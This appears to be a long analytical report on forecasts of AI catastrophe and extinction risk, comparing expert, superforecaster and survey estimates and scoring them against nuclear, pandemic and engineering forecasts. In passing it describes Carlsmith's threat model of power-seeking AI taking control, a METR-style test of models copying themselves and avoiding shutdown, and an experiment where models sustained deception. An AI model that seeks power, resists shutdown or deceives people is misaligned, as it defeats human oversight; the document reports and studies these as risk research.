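Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war in bunkers or on remote islands, whereas an AI might hunt down survivors. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, so their disagreement over the probabilities mattered less for that choice.

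The form of the question may have affected all these numbers. The institute also surveyed members of the public, who at first gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. It then showed them the known probabilities of some rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and their median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained.

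Karger thinks many people who say 2% may mean only that something is unlikely. He gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who he recalls said she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Superforecasters have far more practice with probabilities, and many of the specialists had settled views before they joined, so the effect on them was probably smaller. As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tested this. Even an effect much smaller than the public's could account for the whole gap between 3% and 0.38%.

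### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers hoped that months of argument would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. The specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

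The superforecasters' estimate moved away from the specialists', though mutual persuasion should have brought the two closer together. The specialists may have found the sceptical arguments convincing, or both groups may have reacted to news during the tournament. Karger gives the change little weight. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially influenced the other.

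Participants blamed the format. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. Others, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled waiting more than a week for replies and knowing their teammates mainly as anonymous usernames. About 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Yet the final AI medians include forecasts from 29 or 30 of the 32 AI specialists, so some of those forecasts probably came from people who left before the debate ended.

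Each side also doubted that the other knew enough. McCluskey, who was worried about AI, met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he saw only a small part of the tournament. A sceptical participant who commented at Astral Codex Ten thought most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why disagreement persisted. People who weighed the new evidence carefully should have moved closer together, but people looking for support for their existing views need not have, especially when nobody could soon prove them wrong. Those most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This fits the explanation, but it could also happen if they mostly talked to worried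 colleagues and expected AI to become dangerous only later. The psychological explanation also doesn't account for why the superforecasters were equally unmoved.

The institute tested some of these explanations in a follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. It reported that the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Karger says participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and largely came to understand each other's arguments, but they still hardly converged. A lack of time and attention is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the tournament failed to produce agreement.

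Some of the two groups' forecasts in the follow-up were similar. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause one of a broader set of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

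### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a count that probably treats different deadlines as separate questions. The scored questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. The institute found that superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the third percentile of participants.

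Individual forecasters did no better than the no-change rule or a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Taking the median removes much of the error when some people guess too high and others too low. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

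Nearly all the participants underestimated AI progress, and taking the median can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three standard tests, and to an AI winning a gold medal at the olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
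| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The specialists' forecasts were closer to all four outcomes. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to one, but that treats the outcomes as independent. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence probably favours the specialists by closer to the ratio from a single outcome, between two to one and four to one.

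Both groups also seem to have underestimated spending. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median specialist expected $65 million. According to a 2023 leak, OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, cost $63 million to train.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the specialists 600,000.

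In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may reflect real knowledge, or a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

### Does short-run accuracy show whose risk estimates to trust?

The institute hoped that the early results would help people choose among the long-run forecasts, but they did not. It compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100 and found that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ clearly in their views about extinction.

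The near-zero correlation between measured accuracy and beliefs about risk makes it hard to claim that good forecasters in general are either more or less worried. With 169 people, the 95% interval extends roughly 0.15 in either direction, so a strong relation is unlikely.

This result doesn't exclude a real but weaker relation between forecasting skill and those beliefs. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and each person had to answer only some of the short-range questions, so luck had a large effect on the scores. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which a sample of this size could barely detect. For the 30 or so AI specialists alone, the interval would be more than twice as wide.

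The scores also combine very different subjects. Someone who expected rapid technological change would have done well on AI and badly on climate technology, and the two could cancel out. Comparing AI risk estimates with accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more informative, but it might not reveal much either. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-run forecasts hardly differed. If both groups expected the same things by 2025, the events of 2025 couldn't show which group was right about 2100.

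### What the AI misses say about AI risk

Some people see the AI results as a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimates of risk. McCluskey said that many superforecasters had dismissed recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. If their confidence about AI risk depended on that view, that confidence has lost much of its support. A commenter on the institute's announcement added that Metaculus and Samotsvety, which had done especially well in another forecasting contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but acknowledged that this was a tiny sample.

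The blogger Scott Alexander answered in 2023, before most of the results were in, that fast progress in AI doesn't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Most participants already expected AI to reach human level by 2100, and they disagreed mainly about whether it would then cause a disaster. The institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most had not changed their minds.

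The forecasters' own answers help to show how much the speed of progress should matter. After the tournament the institute asked for the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much, arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The overall risk combines two cases:

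P(extinction) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction | AGI by 2070) + P(no AGI by 2070) × P(extinction | no AGI by 2070)

Since the second part can't be negative, the superforecasters' figures imply at most a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070, and the specialists' imply at most 33%, both surprisingly low. On another question, which used a different definition, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the specialists' was 2046. Medians of separate answers need not be consistent with each other, but the mismatch suggests that some people did not fully account for their own expectations about AI when they estimated its risk.

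Even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2070, the specialists' estimate of extinction risk would be six times the superforecasters'. Alexander is therefore mostly right that the main disagreement is about what happens afterwards. But his argument doesn't justify leaving the superforecasters' estimate unchanged, because by their own reasoning faster progress should raise it, perhaps from about 0.2% to nearly 1%. An early arrival could raise it further by leaving more of the century for something to go wrong. When the institute asked about extinction by 2200 instead, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 3%.

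The groups also disagreed about how strongly AI would affect the economy. AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Growth that fast would be much better evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI than an AI's high score on a written test, because it would show that AI was changing the world outside the laboratory.

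### The questions due in 2030

The next large set of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. As of late 2026, the 1% looks much too low because AI has advanced far faster than the superforecasters expected, though the outcome depends on Bostrom's judgement. If he affirms it, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one; otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one.

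Other questions about AI concern American spending on computer research, the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy from software and information services. The climate questions cover global temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, and again the cost of hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air. The 2024 figures for the last two were so far behind the forecasts that similarly optimistic forecasts for 2030 would need a very sharp change to come true.

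Forecasters also predicted that there would be about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, and estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would cause significant casualties. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the tournament, as both groups would have expected. The median specialist gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. If none happens, that will be very weak evidence about which group's estimate was more accurate.

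The institute said it planned to repeat the tournament. Asking the same people the same questions would show whether those who had been most wrong about AI progress had since changed their estimates of AI risk. The studies that followed were narrower. They included the 2024 nuclear survey, the biosecurity surveys and the project with 22 people who disagreed about AI.

Participants in that last project looked for the events before 2030 that would most change their minds. The best question they found was expected to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates, which was 20 percentage points or more, by only about one point. One of the strongest questions was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this had about a 1% chance of happening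 by 2030. They said that if it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, which is still a twentieth of the worried group's figure.

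## Published probabilities of catastrophe from AI

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Many other published figures are higher. Surveys of AI researchers produce medians of 5% to 10%, and one senior safety researcher at Anthropic puts the risk above 10% for the next ten years. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. But researchers have also predicted in surveys when AI will master particular tasks, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

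### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times, using nearly the same questions. In 2016, it received replies from 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about 21% of those contacted. In 2022, it received 738 replies, a response rate of about 17%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which covered six conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies, or 15%. A fourth survey followed in 2024, and Grace (2025) promised its results soon in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the surveys.

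In each of the first three waves, researchers judged the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", which the later surveys define as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that it would exist, they divided 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 and 2023, respondents also estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The organisers randomly assigned different versions of this second question.

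| Question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

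The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

Extinction through losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction. Yet its median estimate was twice as high in both years. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. Naming a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

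Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5%. Either the researchers expected any disaster to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit. A 5% chance over 100 years is equivalent to 0.05% a year.

The means are far above the medians. Among the same 1,321 people, the median was 5% and the mean was 16%, so a journalist could accurately report either figure. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

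The answers about extinction hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, although OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys and the date by which the researchers expected high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell. People tend to give round numbers, so a median of 5% may hide modest changes of opinion, but there is no sign that faster progress made the researchers much more alarmed.

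Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents received $50, and that people who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the 5% did not result from an excess of worried respondents. It is weaker evidence that the estimate is sound, since people who have hardly considered a question are unlikely to answer it well.

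Self-selection can have a much larger effect when the respondents are an audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a Harvard event on the subject a slightly modified version of the extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems pursuing their own goals would take power from humanity by 2070 in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He split this scenario into six steps and gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

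| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
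| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses nearly all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, about 0.1% a year, and has since raised that estimate. The result depends heavily on the third and fifth steps, for which there is little direct evidence. Putting both at 60% instead of 40% would give 12%, and putting both at 10% would give 0.3%.

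As with Mueller's twenty steps to nuclear terrorism, multiplying the probabilities understates the risk if the analyst forgets that the earlier steps, if they happen, make the later ones more likely. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. The third, fourth and fifth steps have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70% if it is hard, and 10%, 40% and 10% if it is easy. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's inputs, and multiplying them with his other steps gives his 5%. Calculating the two cases separately and averaging the results gives 11%, nearly all of it from the case in which AI is hard to control.

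Carlsmith avoided this error if he fully imagined each condition before choosing the next number, which is difficult. His chain also leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to make weapons, so his 5% is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

A chain overstates the risk if it omits something else that has to go wrong. Suppose governments would have a 50% chance of shutting down dangerous systems after the first serious accidents. If the fifth step doesn't already allow for this, the total should be half as large. People may also hesitate to assign 1% to a step they can easily picture. Six guesses of 50% multiply to 1.6%, even if one step is practically impossible.

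In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave at least roughly even odds to every trait except taking actions to gain power, which the fourth step of Carlsmith's argument depends on.

### What individuals have said

Individual estimates are hard to compare because people have different outcomes in mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" may mean extinction, an existential catastrophe or a permanent loss of power. The table gives the outcome and period for several well-known estimates.

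| Person and date | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, 2023 | AI wipes out humanity | None given | Below 0.01% |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher, April 2023 | AI takes over | None given | 22% |
| Christiano, April 2023 | Most humans die | Within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Christiano, April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
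| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, October 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | None given | 10% to 25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist, June 2024 | Extinction | 100 years | 99.9% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, December 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 10% |

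Estimates also varied widely in the 2022 tournament, where all the forecasters answered the same question. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Christiano's three figures show why a quoted "probability of doom" needs its definition. All three come from the same article, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. He called his numbers "just best guesses" and said he gave different ones on different days, usually without new evidence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes his September 2026 warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That sounds more urgent than his 2023 article, but without a number nobody can say how far his estimate moved.

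Hinton had earlier put the risk at 10%. In 2024 he told BBC radio it was 10% to 20%, and said that AI was developing much faster than he had expected. In September 2026 he called 10% a reasonable estimate, so his published figures have not risen steadily. He also said in 2024 that his own view was above 50%, but that he gave a lower number because other experts disagreed. Such figures partly reflect other people's views, so they shouldn't count as independent estimates.

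The statements of September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the responses, including Hubinger's. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was also worried but said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction.

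Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers only ten years. That is over 1% a year, about twenty times the annual rate implied by the AI Impacts survey's median for the next century. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, so he knows the technical problems well. But ten years without extinction would be only weak evidence against his estimate, because that outcome has a 90% chance if he is right and about a 99.5% chance at the survey's rate, a ratio of 1.1 to one.

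These estimates were also public warnings. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers urging governments and rivals to restrain the whole field. Wanting a slowdown may affect which numbers they publish, though Coxon thought executives usually made their fears sound milder in public than in private. The people who spoke up that week were also not a random sample of AI researchers.

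### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to question the same people repeatedly. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry, but more than half were economists or researchers at policy think tanks.

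In May and June 2026 the institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked for estimates in two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

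| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the estimates roughly fivefold. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the estimate for 2030 rises more than twelvefold. The experts expected AI to account for about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

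An overall forecast also requires the chance of each scenario. Someone who gave rapid progress one chance in four, and used the slow-progress estimate for everything else, would get a 4% risk by 2100. The panel's answers don't include this chance. The institute asked what share of panelists would later say that reality most resembled the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. The two can differ because someone who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, even if they were also sure that the majority would choose another. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

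The experts gave 10% assuming rapid progress, slightly below the 12% that AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament without that assumption. The later panel includes many economists and policy researchers, whereas the tournament's specialists worked on AI, so the lower figure doesn't show that specialists have become less worried.

The panel's accuracy is easier to test on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public gave 35%. Such an event would be evidence for the experts over the public by a ratio of 1.8 to one, and its absence would be evidence for the public by 1.7 to one. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the event, if it happens, would come by 2035.

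Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. As with the 2008 commission's forecast about weapons of mass destruction, how the forecast is scored depends on exactly how the event is defined.

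In 2025, and again nine months later, the same 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which closed about half the gap between the groups.

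### When researchers expected human-level AI

Estimates of when AI will match people have a longer record than estimates of catastrophe. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, an easier standard than AI Impacts later used (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives the survey's median dates and notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the most cited researchers in AI.

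| Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance of automating all occupations by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2022 | 2040 | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Two of the dates in the 10% column have passed, and no machine met either standard in time. A 10% forecast is compatible with that outcome, so these results provide little evidence about the researchers' accuracy.

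The dates depend heavily on the wording and format of the question. In 2023 the researchers put the automation of all occupations 69 years later than the arrival of machines that could do all tasks, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Some respondents gave the chance of high-level machine intelligence within a fixed number of years, and their answers implied even odds after 34 years. Others named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and their answers put that year 17 years away. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

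The questions stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, so wording can't explain the change. The estimated date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year in the six years before 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT.

The 2026 panel considered whether AI could outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly all work that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it could. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. In its summary, the institute calls 2050 the median forecast, but the two answers together imply only about a 40% chance by that year.

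### Which milestones came early

Researchers have been most clearly wrong about mathematics. In a 2023 survey, they gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. The survey required the AI to work without further human help, so whether the proof strictly counts depends on how the work was divided. Even so, 2050 now looks more than twenty years too late.

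| Task | Survey | Even odds by | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Done, several years early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Missed the date |
| Build a website that handles payments | 2023 | 2028 | Done early |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not done |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | AI proves theorems of this standard |
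| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2023 | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI |

AI has generally beaten the forecasts for writing, programming and mathematics, while progress on physical work has been slower. Between 2016 and 2023, the researchers moved their dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants later, but moved the date for automating AI researchers earlier. In 2016 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2049, but by 2023 they expected it around 2030, according to AI Impacts.

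In the 2025 journal version of the survey report, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say that the forecast dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from 2016 had since moved later. Some of these apparent delays in AI progress may come from the survey's format, because respondents had to say how far in the future each task was, even if AI might already have mastered it. If researchers in 2016 expected AI to master a task by 2019 and it did, respondents in 2023 would still have had to give a date after 2023.

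Members of the 2025 panel disagreed widely about mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis favours an 81% forecast over a 30% one by 2.7 to one. The proof came 14 years before the deadline, but a forecast for 2040 alone can't be scored on how early the event happens.

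Within weeks, AI almost reached the panel's software forecast for the end of 2026. METR measures the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

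## What the cases have in common and whether their lessons apply to AI

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI catastrophe, so anyone deciding how far to trust one has to look at forecasts of other dangers. The table below lists forecasts with a usable probability and a known outcome. It treats Russell's exception as 5%, Snow's "certainty" as 100% and "more likely than not" as 51%. For reactors and the Shuttle, it gives the chance of at least one accident, calculated from a rate. Each group's row gives the score for its average or median forecast, which is usually better than a typical member's score.

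The forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine show how much a score depends on the date of the forecast. Metaculus users gave an invasion before 2023 a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. These forecasts come from *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an essay by a product manager at Metaculus.

| Source and date | Event | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier |
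|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1950 | Extinction, barbarism or world government by 2000 | 95% | No | 0.90 |
| Snow, 1960 | Some nuclear bombs go off by 1970 | 100% | No | 1.00 |
| Specialists, 1997 | Nuclear use in combat by 2022 | 11% | No | 0.01 |
| Generalists, 1997 | The same | 18% | No | 0.03 |
| Metaculus users, December 2021 | Russia invades Ukraine before 2023 | 34% | Yes | 0.44 |
| Metaculus users, February 2022 | The same | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
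| Allison, 2004 | Nuclear terrorism in the United States by 2014 | 51% | No | 0.26 |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere by 2015 | 29.2% | No | 0.09 |
| Bunn, 2006 | Nuclear terrorism anywhere by 2016 | 29% | No | 0.08 |
| Garwin, 2007 | Nuclear explosion in an American or European city by 2017 | 89% | No | 0.80 |
| Commission, 2008 | Nuclear or biological terrorism by 2013 | 51% | No | 0.26 |
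| Allison, 2018 | Nuclear terrorism anywhere by 2024 | 51% | No | 0.26 |
| Vaccine advisers, 1976 | Swine flu pandemic | 2% to 20% | No | 0.0004 to 0.04 |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Natural pandemic kills a million people by 2100 | 60% | Yes, if COVID-19 was natural | 0.16 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Core melt in 5,000 American reactor-years | 22% | Yes | 0.61 |
| Rose and Sweeting, 2016 | Core melt anywhere within ten years | 70% | No | 0.49 |
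| NASA managers, 1986 | Shuttle lost in the next 110 flights | 0.1% | Yes | 0.998 |
| NASA engineers, 1986 | The same | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| NASA, February 2025 | Asteroid 2024 YR4 hits the Earth in 2032 | 3.1% | Ruled out | 0.001 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI wins mathematics olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 |
| Specialists, 2022 | The same | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 |

These scores don't show which forecasters were better, because some questions were much harder than others. There are also fewer separate tests than rows, because six rows depend on almost the same fact, that no terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb.

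### Which way the errors ran

Public estimates of the risk of war and terrorism were mostly too high. The evidence that they were too high is strong for Snow and Garwin but weak for Bunn. Kennedy's forecasts of how many countries would have the bomb were also too high. Official engineering estimates tended to be too low. NASA's managers underestimated the chance of losing a Shuttle by a factor of about 1,500, and most ways of counting core melts suggest that the 1975 reactor study's estimate was three to ten times too low. Rose and Sweeting, who were not responsible for any reactors, gave a rate that now looks somewhat high.

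Selective quotation could produce much of this pattern. Suppose the true chance of a war is 10%, and a hundred people estimate it. Ninety say 5% and ten say 55%, so the average is right. If newspapers quote only the ten, historians who rely on those quotes will conclude that experts exaggerated the danger more than fivefold. Mueller's collection of Cold War quotations has this selection problem.

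Reassuring estimates are remembered for a different reason. Governments investigate accidents, so the low estimates that preceded them become famous, while nobody investigates an agency whose low estimate was right. Institutions can also suppress frightening numbers. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld its contractor's alarming estimate of reactor accidents, though it also withheld a far more comforting one.

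Surveys that keep every answer avoid most of this selection, and they show much smaller errors. Specialists raised fewer false alarms about nuclear proliferation than generalists did, although Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate dangers in their own field because alarm makes their knowledge more valuable. When specialists put the chance that a country would declare itself a nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Both groups slightly underestimated border changes. So experts in general seem far less alarmist than the famous quotations suggest. Selection explains less of the gap at NASA, where managers and engineers were judging the same vehicle, although Feynman collected the engineers' figures after the first accident.

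### Four differences between the cases

| Danger | Smaller events to count | Estimators' stake | Deadline | Could the forecast change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Crises and false alarms | Campaigns, military budgets | Rare in warnings, usual in surveys | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | Thefts, ordinary attacks | Campaigns for nuclear security | Usual | Yes |
| Pandemics | Many outbreaks | Health officials and virologists defend their programmes | Sometimes | Yes, mainly through the response |
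| Reactors and the Shuttle | Failed pumps, worn seals | The builder or operator often makes the estimate | A rate per year or flight | Yes, through repairs |
| Asteroids | Small impacts, measured orbits | Little | An exact date | Only if someone could deflect the asteroid |
| AI | Failures in tests and in use | Companies, safety groups and their critics | Often missing | Yes |

Asteroid forecasters have the advantage on every point, and their forecasts have held up best. AI forecasters are much closer to those who warned of nuclear war and terrorism.

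Small AI failures are easy to find, but nobody knows how to get from their frequency to the chance of a catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites one experiment in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time and another in which they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. A reactor analyst who knows how often a pump fails can use the plant's design to work out what happens next, but Lohn points out that no such design shows how far people would follow an AI's advice in a real crisis. Counts of AI failures are also unreliable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it contains the failures that journalists considered newsworthy.

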